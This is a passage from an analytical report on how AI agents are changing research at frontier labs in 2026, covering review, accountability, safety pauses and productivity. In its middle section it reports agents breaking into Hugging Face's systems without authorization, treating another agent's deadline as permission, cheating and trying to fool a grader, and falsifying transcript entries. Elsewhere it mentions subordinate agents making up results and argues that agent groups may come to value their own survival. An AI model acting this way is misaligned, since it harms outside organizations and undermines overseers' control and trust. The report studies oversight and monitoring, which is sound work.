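The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data and presented the failures as findings. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap."

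Slow checking does not explain these failures. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning their experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues add that the AI reviewer may not have been a good judge. Both papers were bad, so it might have rejected any paper.

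Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Several of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A second run on the question about tables, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures, which makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused them. However, Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and the results may not hold for newer models.

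Their method also shows how much time expert judgment can take. They could study only two papers because each needed days of review by someone who knew the question well. If a laboratory's agents wrote 100 such papers a week and each took an expert two days to judge, the laboratory would need 40 full-time experts. It would have few to spare, since the same people might otherwise be deciding what to study next.

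An AI reviewer would not have to be perfect to replace some of this work, because human reviewers are inconsistent too. Kirgis and colleagues note that the NeurIPS conference twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Anthropic has some evidence that models are improving at research judgment. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answers from the best model of November 2025 in 51 percent of cases, and the answers from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, in 64 percent. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred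 the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The judge evidently did not always favor Claude, but the models would often have replaced a good decision with a worse one.

### AI agents as reviewers

Code review falls between running a test and judging a research paper. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code before it can merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that these reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviews would have added to what people were already catching. But Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms Claude would have raised, or how many bugs it would miss if people stopped reviewing. The bugs were also in a finished product, and may differ from subtle mistakes in a training recipe.

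Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* In a lights-off factory, AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells coding agents. The team collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each one to the change that introduced it, and asked agents to review that change without telling them it contained a bug.

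On a benchmark of 1,000 changes to open-source software, the best agent named the bug in its top five comments 71.9 percent of the time, up from a best score of 47.7 percent five months earlier. It found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged and 64.2 percent of those that people discovered only afterwards. Performance fell by up to 25.5 percent on private company code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. Agents also did worse on large, varied changes and sometimes relied on misleading comments in the code. A frontier laboratory's code is likely to present all of these difficulties, though the laboratory could give its agents more background than the benchmark did.

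The saving can be large even at this level. In the laboratory with 800 weekly changes, agents could clear the 600 simplest, and people could read the rest without a backlog. The benefit is less certain when people still read everything and AI only helps. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and didn't save them time.

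As output rises, reviewers also have to be more accurate to keep the number of missed flaws from growing. Suppose 5 percent of changes contain a serious flaw. At 100 changes a week there are five flaws, and reviewers who catch 80 percent of them miss one. At 800 changes there are 40, and reviewers have to catch 97.5 percent to miss only one. A single AI reviewer that caught 72 percent would miss about 11. Adding copies of it would help less than adding independent reviewers, because the copies share blind spots.

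Yang and colleagues worried that the AI judges they used for scoring might favor answers from their own model families, so they took the majority verdict of three models from different companies. A laboratory could mix its reviewers in the same way. However, adding reviewers did not help much in their benchmark. Using several agents improved bug detection by up to 4.7 percent at more than five times the cost, while encouraging one agent to explore the code further improved it by up to 5.8 percent and raised the cost by about 10 percent.

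Copies can still catch one another's mistakes when they have something to check against. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent had made up or misrepresented results. The agent in charge, which had been told to double-check such work, caught all five. A made-up number is easy to detect if the experiment's output is on file. The same agents failed to correct a poor choice of data, which they could not have detected by checking results against saved output.

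People could check for mistakes that all the AI reviewers make by rereading a random sample of approved changes, separately from any audit the law requires. If they read 200 and found no serious flaw, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of approved changes had one, assuming they would recognize it. A sample of that size would reveal a reviewer that had stopped working, but it would not guarantee the earlier standard of one escaped flaw a week, since 1.5 percent of 800 changes is 12.

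### Records written for agents

Part of the effort of checking research goes into working out what the researcher did. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, examined 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers and judged that the papers fully specified only 45.4 percent of them. Papers also tend to leave out failed experiments, so later researchers may repeat them.

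Liu and colleagues propose replacing the paper with an Agent-Native Research Artifact, a folder of files that agents can search and run. It has four parts: the claims and the reasoning behind them, the code with its settings, a map of everything the researchers tried, and the raw results. An agent can fill in the folder during the work by recording decisions and dead ends from its conversations with researchers. A laboratory can also show a checking agent the code but not the results, so the agent has to reproduce the numbers instead of copying them.

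In tests reported by Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) in *Agent-Native Research Artifacts*, a set of workshop slides, agents answered 93.7 percent of questions about a project correctly when they had such a folder, compared with 72.4 percent when they had the paper and its code. The success rate for reproducing results rose less, from 57.4 to 64.4 percent. Both conditions used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge did not know which condition it was judging. Better records made it much easier to find out what someone had done, but agents still failed at more than a third of the reproduction work.

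Reproducing a result also doesn't establish that it matters. If one of the rejected papers had come with a perfect folder, another agent could have confirmed every number without learning that the data were a poor choice. Liu and colleagues accept this limit. Their review system automates objective checks and leaves significance, novelty and taste to people.

The record of failures can even mislead agents. On five open-ended research tasks, agents with the folders made useful progress sooner every time but finished with a better score on only three. The record kept some agents from repeating past failures but discouraged others from trying approaches outside the earlier attempts. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gave up on promising ideas after weak tests, and a shared record would have listed those ideas as dead ends. A laboratory that relied on such records would have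 to check negative results as carefully as positive ones, because one agent's hasty conclusion could deter all the others.

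## Who answers for decisions, and what that costs in time

Suppose a laboratory's agents test the 8-bit change so thoroughly that nobody disputes the results. In this invented example, the change would save $50 million on a $500 million training run but have a 2 percent chance of ruining the run. The expected loss is $10 million, so on average the change saves money. An owner with enough money for only one run might still refuse it, while a richer owner might accept. Even when both have the same verified results, accountability is still needed to settle who may choose and who has to explain the choice if the run fails.

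Someone who can lose money, a job or a lawsuit has to answer for the decision. Better checking doesn't remove that need, because even an agent that estimates the risk perfectly doesn't own the $500 million, and a court can't collect damages from it.

### Who wants an answer

The people who insist on accountability are mostly outside the workforce, starting with the owners, because they supply the money. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had to describe its risks to investors. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, the company disclosed in its October filing that training of a new model had been delayed by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so people at the company had to know what was happening and vouch for it.

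Customers and other businesses want to know who will pay if an agent damages their systems. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An insurer that covered such damage could require human approval of risky runs, as a fire insurer can require sprinklers.

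Regulators and the public may not accept a company's own approval. Dave Karpf questions whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, a demand that no approval procedure would satisfy, however fast (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

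### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' computer-security skills when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined the attack.

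The agents organized themselves without a human manager and developed signals for putting work on hold, vetoing a plan and claiming a task. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and nine of the thirty agents that METR sampled had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group, and the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone.

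These agents cooperated without being told to, which is evidence against the view that large groups of agents need people to coordinate them. OpenAI believes the behavior grew out of its multi-agent training, so the training that might make coordination easier may also produce coordination that nobody wants.

The incident is weaker evidence that agents coordinate efficiently. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but only a small minority took part. The participating agents got in one another's way, and one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

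OpenAI also gained nothing from the effort. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that dropped their assigned tasks to pursue whatever might help the "collective." Most had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader would reject those answers. Days of further work did not improve their scores. Many of these agents shared an objective, as Imas and colleagues think copies can, but it was to fool the grader, which was not the objective OpenAI had given them.

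Some agents were also careless about permission. One recognized that it should not run unauthorized code on another company's systems, and paused. A second agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization, although the second had no authority to give it. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that people at OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A team there noticed unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not grasp its significance. Lost messages between teams are a human-specific friction that an AI-native laboratory might reduce. OpenAI estimates that its current automated monitoring would have alerted the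 security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, if it had covered those tests.

### Owners and AI managers

Patel expects AI managers to know everything about a company whose shareholders know almost nothing. The incident suggests why more records may not close that gap. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though these were small tests and easy to notice. In Redwood's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people and mainly wanted to deceive an automated grader. But an owner who relied on the same records would still be misled.

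The conflict of interest could go beyond test scores. Sunehag argues that keeping a group of agents organized can give the group goals that its users never assigned, including the group's own survival. An AI manager that runs 5,000 agents might have to advise the owners on whether its project deserves chips for another three months. If it has come to value the project's survival, it has the same conflict of interest as a human division head whose job depends on the answer. Sunehag wants developers to train agents to leave authority over their organization with their users, even when other agents try to redirect them. OpenAI has begun building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

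Sunehag's argument is largely theoretical, and the July agents seem to have acted more to pass their tests than to preserve the group. If he is right, though, better coordination among agents would give owners more reason to withhold money until someone explains a proposal to them, which is a crude safeguard and takes time.

### What the pauses cost

The best evidence on the time involved comes from three pauses at leading laboratories. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. A second pause, described in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, ended on October 1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the third in *We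 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). That pause affected pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

| Company | What stopped | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger safeguards after the July incident and signs that its unreleased Astra model could be dangerous |
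| OpenAI, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident involved |

Before its two-week pause in AI training, OpenAI had never paused any of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company was partly following its own policy, which committed it to pause once a model reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk.

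These lengths are only a rough guide to the work lost. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on August 26, after the two-week pause had ended, but OpenAI says the pause did not halt all research. Anthropic also continued smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, although the investor filing leads its author to believe that the company did move something.

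Much of this time went into repairing real security weaknesses, which a careful laboratory would have had to fix anyway, so not all of it was due to accountability. But the companies could have kept training during the repairs. They waited because someone with authority decided the risk was unacceptable.

Amdahl's law implies that such waits take up a larger share of the total time as other work gets faster. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. Suppose a laboratory takes 180 days to produce a model, including 25 days of pauses. If agents did the other 155 days' work five times as fast, the model would take 56 days, nearly half of them pauses. The laboratory would produce the model 3.2 times as fast as before, rather than five times.

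Agents could shorten the pauses too. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws for it to fix. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Agents can do a growing share of this work, so a future pause that depends on repairs might last days rather than the weeks these took.

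A waiting period fixed in calendar days takes up more of the development cycle as agents shorten that cycle. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work at once. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. At a laboratory that produced a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model off this research for 12 percent of the time, and a 90-day wait for 75 percent. The laboratory would lose a smaller share of its research than that, because it could keep using the previous model. But if agents cut the cycle to 60 days, a 90-day wait would end 30 days after the next model arrived. The rule is meant to slow that cycle, so a laboratory could not lawfully avoid the delay by reorganizing.

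### Duties that bring in outsiders

Existing rules rely more on disclosure and inspection than on making developers wait. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their developers. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. Reports and audits take staff time, but they need not delay any particular training run.

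Safety cases could delay a research organization built around AI agents. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI has proposed requiring them before frontier training runs continue. If a 90-day run had to stop at four checkpoints while reviewers spent five days on each case, it would take 110 days. Training could continue during the reviews, but then some of it would happen before reviewers had approved it.

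Amodei's proposals for federal law would add more such stops. According to Common Dreams, they include risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators inside each company with "employee-like access." In October, Anthropic voluntarily agreed to part of this, an independent evaluation by METR.

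The Hugging Face investigation shows how long outside scrutiny can take and how limited it can be without legal force. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16, and published on August 26. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned remedies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked for the analysis and limited the period it covered.

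METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR also admits that, while drafting the report, it considered whether its investigation might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to consider this. On the online forum LessWrong, one reader of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called for the kind of access given to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and for legislation if companies would not grant it.

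### Delegation, automation and competition

People who expect accountability to take little time can reasonably point out that owners do not have to approve everything themselves. They could let agents approve any change that costs less than $10,000 and is easy to undo. If that covered 790 of a laboratory's 800 weekly changes, people would have to decide only ten. This would save less time if the frontier run had to wait for those ten decisions.

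OpenAI already delegates some oversight to AI reviewers, which are one of the controls on its agents' actions in its products. In its research, automated monitors look for dangerous behavior and alert staff, who are supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The company is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, and it eventually wants severe alerts to shut down activity automatically.

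The decision to stop work is easier to delegate than the decision to start it, because a false alarm usually wastes a few hours of work, while a mistaken approval can do lasting damage. Delegating the decision to stop is also more urgent. The agents in July exchanged more than 500 messages and files an hour on average, so they could do a great deal in the half hour a person needs to read an alert.

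Automated oversight mostly replaces waiting with extra computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would therefore run about a sixth fewer agents, but they would wait for a person only if something went wrong.

Audits are partly automated too. METR describes the AI agents that did much of its analysis as "often-unreliable." The agents let three people cover more than a thousand transcripts in a few weeks, but the people still had to answer for the conclusions. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards. But on October 22, three weeks after training resumed, the two organizations said they had not verified the fixes, so their confirmation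 was apparently not a condition for restarting.

Competition might erode these controls, since a company that delays sets back its own work and not its rivals'. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but according to the article, there is no assurance that laboratories will give themselves enough time under market pressure. UNN interprets the gap between Anthropic's own 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as a sign of that pressure. So far, though, there is little evidence that competition shortens pauses. The leading companies paused more in the second half of 2026 than they had before, and Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied by January.

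Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply. A US law would stop American laboratories from gaining on one another by skipping a required wait, but it would not bind competitors abroad. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead.

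## What has happened at labs that have begun to reorganize

Anthropic and OpenAI gave agents a much larger share of their research in 2026. Both publish figures on the change, but nearly all are self-reported, and outsiders cannot check the underlying records. Agents clearly write a lot of code and run many experiments at both companies, but it is much less clear that this is making the companies' models improve faster.

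### Anthropic's figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

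If Claude had taken over 80 percent of engineers' work and needed no human time, each engineer would get five times as much work done. But engineers also decide what to build, wait for tests and read one another's changes. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI lets people easily generate "lots of very low value code." That guess was about weaker models than Anthropic has now.

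Some of the extra output is useful but hard to value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have been done, so it did not free up four years of anyone's time to work on the next model.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds a large gain plausible but thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

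METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in a February report to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The March poll also relied on people's estimates of their own productivity.

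In September, the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale's main levels.

| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below AL3 | People, with less AI involvement or none | Under 10% |
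| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI works with no human involvement | None |

In February, Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work. According to Mint, Anthropic based its index of Claude's share on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

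Ghaffary called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models, but the index measures shares of the work, which are compatible with different overall speedups. Suppose the shares correspond to staff time. If the work Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. If the collaborative work also became 1.6 times as fast, the work overall would go twice as fast.

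People can supervise only a tiny part of what the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform do. Automated monitors check every action before it happens, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person, but this number does not show how many problems the monitors miss. An AI-native laboratory would have to handle supervision much like this.

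### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern." OpenAI defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still choose the tasks and judge the results.

From January to July, people also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. It counted interventions but didn't report how long they took, so a one-line correction counts the same as an afternoon of help.

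The median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, now uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices the company charges customers. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly.

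OpenAI reports that several of its teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. When an agent can explain the infrastructure, two people no longer have to find time to talk. An Anthropic employee described the same change with some regret, calling each question that goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration." Agents have therefore removed some of the friction of coordinating people, even without a full redesign of the laboratory, though neither company reports how much time this saves.

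### Has progress doubled?

By contrast, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its rate of progress attributable to AI in its September 2026 system card, a safety report released with a new model. This finding is also self-reported, and a company may have reasons to be cautious about claiming rapid acceleration in a safety document.

The finding seems to conflict with the poll, in which staff thought they were four times as productive, but whether it does depends on how much faster people must work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated that a doubling would require a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast. It interprets a model by the AI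 Futures Project, a forecasting group, as putting the figure at around eight.

To compare the estimates, suppose that progress grows as a fixed power of labor productivity:

progress speedup = (productivity gain)^a

The exponent a is chosen so that each estimate produces a doubling at the stated gain. For a fivefold gain, a = ln 2 / ln 5, or about 0.43.

| Productivity gain needed to double progress | Faster progress if staff are 4 times as productive | Faster progress if staff are twice as productive |
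|---|---|---|
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 30% | 14% |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 59% | 26% |
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 82% | 35% |

Under all of the estimates, a fourfold gain would produce less than a doubling, so the finding does not refute the poll. The finding also does not show that AI has had little effect, since even an 82 percent acceleration would fall short of the threshold. If the true gain is only twofold, the acceleration might be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between models.

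Benchmark scores don't establish whether AI labor has sped up progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, discusses Anthropic's estimates of its progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The company's models began to improve 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it changed with Opus 4.6. The larger figure depends on a jump over the two months before Mythos Preview, too short a period to establish a lasting acceleration. The jump could also have come from a larger model or a better training method rather than AI labor.

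AI progress has already nearly doubled in pace once for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged and labs put more emphasis on reinforcement learning. Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code at the time. A clear doubling in the pace of progress in 2026 would therefore not by itself show that agents, or a reorganization around them, had caused it.

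### Laboratories that start with agents

Core Automation is a new company, so it has no old procedures to replace. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes its plan to become "the most automated AI lab in the world," starting with its own research. Tworek, who left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years, wants small teams with capable agents to do work that used to take entire organizations. The company also plans to develop new learning algorithms, but it announced no results at its launch. According to AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation*, Tworek thinks the bottleneck will shift to verification as agents generate more ideas than people can inspect.

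Mirendil, founded by former researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other laboratories, has more results. Hamid, an investor in the company, calls it "a frontier lab rebuilt from scratch around AI" in *Mirendil* (2026), a description that is partly promotion. In October 2026, Mirendil said that one researcher had built a coding model, Mirendil-Base, in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing power. Agents wrote more than 99 percent of the code and helped with experiments and troubleshooting. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) reports that the researcher chose which approaches to pursue and assessed the results.

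Mirendil tested how well the model predicted code in seven repositories published after its training. The model averaged 0.222 bits per byte, where lower is better. Kimi K3, a leading open model, scored 0.193, and three other large models scored between 0.242 and 0.247. The comparison is uneven because Mirendil ran it itself and two of the other models had already gone through post-training. The test also didn't measure how well the models complete programming tasks.

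If the account is accurate, the project took far less labor than usual. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), says that a model of this size normally takes at least several dozen people. Thirty people working for three and a half months would put in 105 person-months, compared with the researcher's 3.5. But a team of thirty might have finished just as soon, so the project does not show that a laboratory built around agents develops models faster.

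Mirendil avoided coordination between researchers by having only one. The researcher did not have to persuade four teams to accept a change or compete with colleagues over the direction of the run. This is strong evidence that some pretraining work does not need a large human team, but weaker evidence about a frontier laboratory, where many research programs contribute to the same model. The project also had well-known methods to follow. The agents wrote their own training software, but they used general-purpose libraries and had popular open-source projects as examples.

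杨 (2026) reports in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* that Mirendil thinks the bottleneck is moving from specialist staff to computing power, data and researchers' judgment. 凤凰网, however, concludes that the barrier to training such models has hardly fallen. Both could be right, since a newcomer would still need millions of dollars and someone able to tell which of the agents' results to trust. Mirendil was training two larger models when it announced its first. In November it raised $1 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), so it has the money to test whether its way of working remains effective as it grows.

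Autoscience, another startup, has 100 agents work independently on the same problem and keeps the best result. This is pooled work, which needs little coordination. R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* reports that the company's system won a silver medal in a public data-science competition against 3,300 teams. That result is more independent than the others, but competitions supply a problem and a score. Eliot Cowan, the chief executive, says automated research produces so much that the burden has shifted from finding good ideas to "implementing those research ideas in your model." Implementation requires fitting the agents' separate results into one system.

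### Why output has risen more than progress

Poor measurement explains part of the gap. Eight times as much code may mean productivity rose fourfold or less, and in the table above, a fourfold gain corresponds to an acceleration of 30 to 82 percent. A reader commenting on a Redwood Research post argues that measuring the share of work AI does ignores how AI changes which work a company takes on. Better measures would shrink the gap but would not by themselves show what limits the acceleration that remains.

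Scarce computing power is a plausible limit on research progress, and an episode at OpenAI supports this. In August, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class work in the reinforcement-learning jobs it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop, so researchers evidently had other uses for the machines. But people can fill a cluster with low-value experiments, so this does not show that more chips would have produced proportionally more progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also summarizes an estimate that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. That estimate covers AI use generally, but a laboratory's agents need some of the same capacity.

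Computing power does not explain every failure. Kirgis and colleagues had experts review papers by AI agents that had left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the same experiment, reports that the agents also gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore. Anthropic replies to such objections that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents with poor judgment could still speed up research a great deal while people chose the direction.

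The clearest evidence of a coordination problem at Anthropic is its queue for human code review, which remained a bottleneck even though Claude now reads every change before it merges. The company also has far more new ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue. This could be because its staff can't review and combine so much work, but it could also be because the company lacks the chips to test it all or because its agents can't tell which ideas deserve testing.

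The reorganization may also be too recent to have had much effect. At OpenAI, agents' total working time overtook people's only in June 2026. If a model takes nine months from early experiments to release, a model released in September began the previous December, when Claude probably led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research. Electrified factories had a similar delay before their largest gains. This explanation is hard to refute in 2026 because it predicts little visible change so far. It will be less convincing if several more generations of models are released without an acceleration. The 2026 pauses do not explain Anthropic's finding, because the company's six-week pause in pretraining began two months after it published the system card.

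Researchers cannot separate these causes using the published data, because the models, the supply of chips and the way people worked all changed in the same months. A laboratory could learn more by recording how long each proposed change spends being written, reviewed, tested and approved. It could also give some teams twice the computing power, let others merge low-risk changes without human review, and count how many of each group's improvements hold up in larger runs. If only the extra computing power helped, human review was probably not the main constraint. If neither helped, weak research judgment would become a more likely explanation.

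## What each view implies for forecasts of automated AI research

Most forecasts of automated AI research extrapolate from how well AI systems do single tasks. The best-known input is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. Forecasters can extend the trend to estimate when the horizon will reach a month or a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Its 22 authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

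METR's tasks are self-contained, so a time horizon of three months would mean that an agent can often do what one skilled person could do alone in three months. Fifty people who spend three months preparing a training run also need one another's results, share a cluster and wait for decisions from outside the team. The time horizon doesn't measure how well an agent would cope with these dependencies, or whether it would work in a laboratory that had eliminated most of them.

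### What benchmarks leave out

Barres and colleagues examined how often AI benchmarks include such conditions. They used organization theory to derive six features of work that can make a task harder inside an organization. They collected 522 prominent benchmarks from two industry indexes, conference papers that won awards or featured prominently in the program, and the reports that leading AI companies publish with their models.

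Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, read the paper or web page describing each benchmark. It recorded whether the benchmark's creators mentioned each feature, claimed it as part of the test, or measured performance on it separately. The model had to support every positive answer with a quotation, and the researchers discarded answers whose quotations did not appear in the text.

| Feature | What makes the work harder | Benchmarks claiming it |
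|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | The work has to fit with what others are doing | 19 (4%) |
| Information | Facts are scattered, contradictory or unwritten | 66 (13%) |
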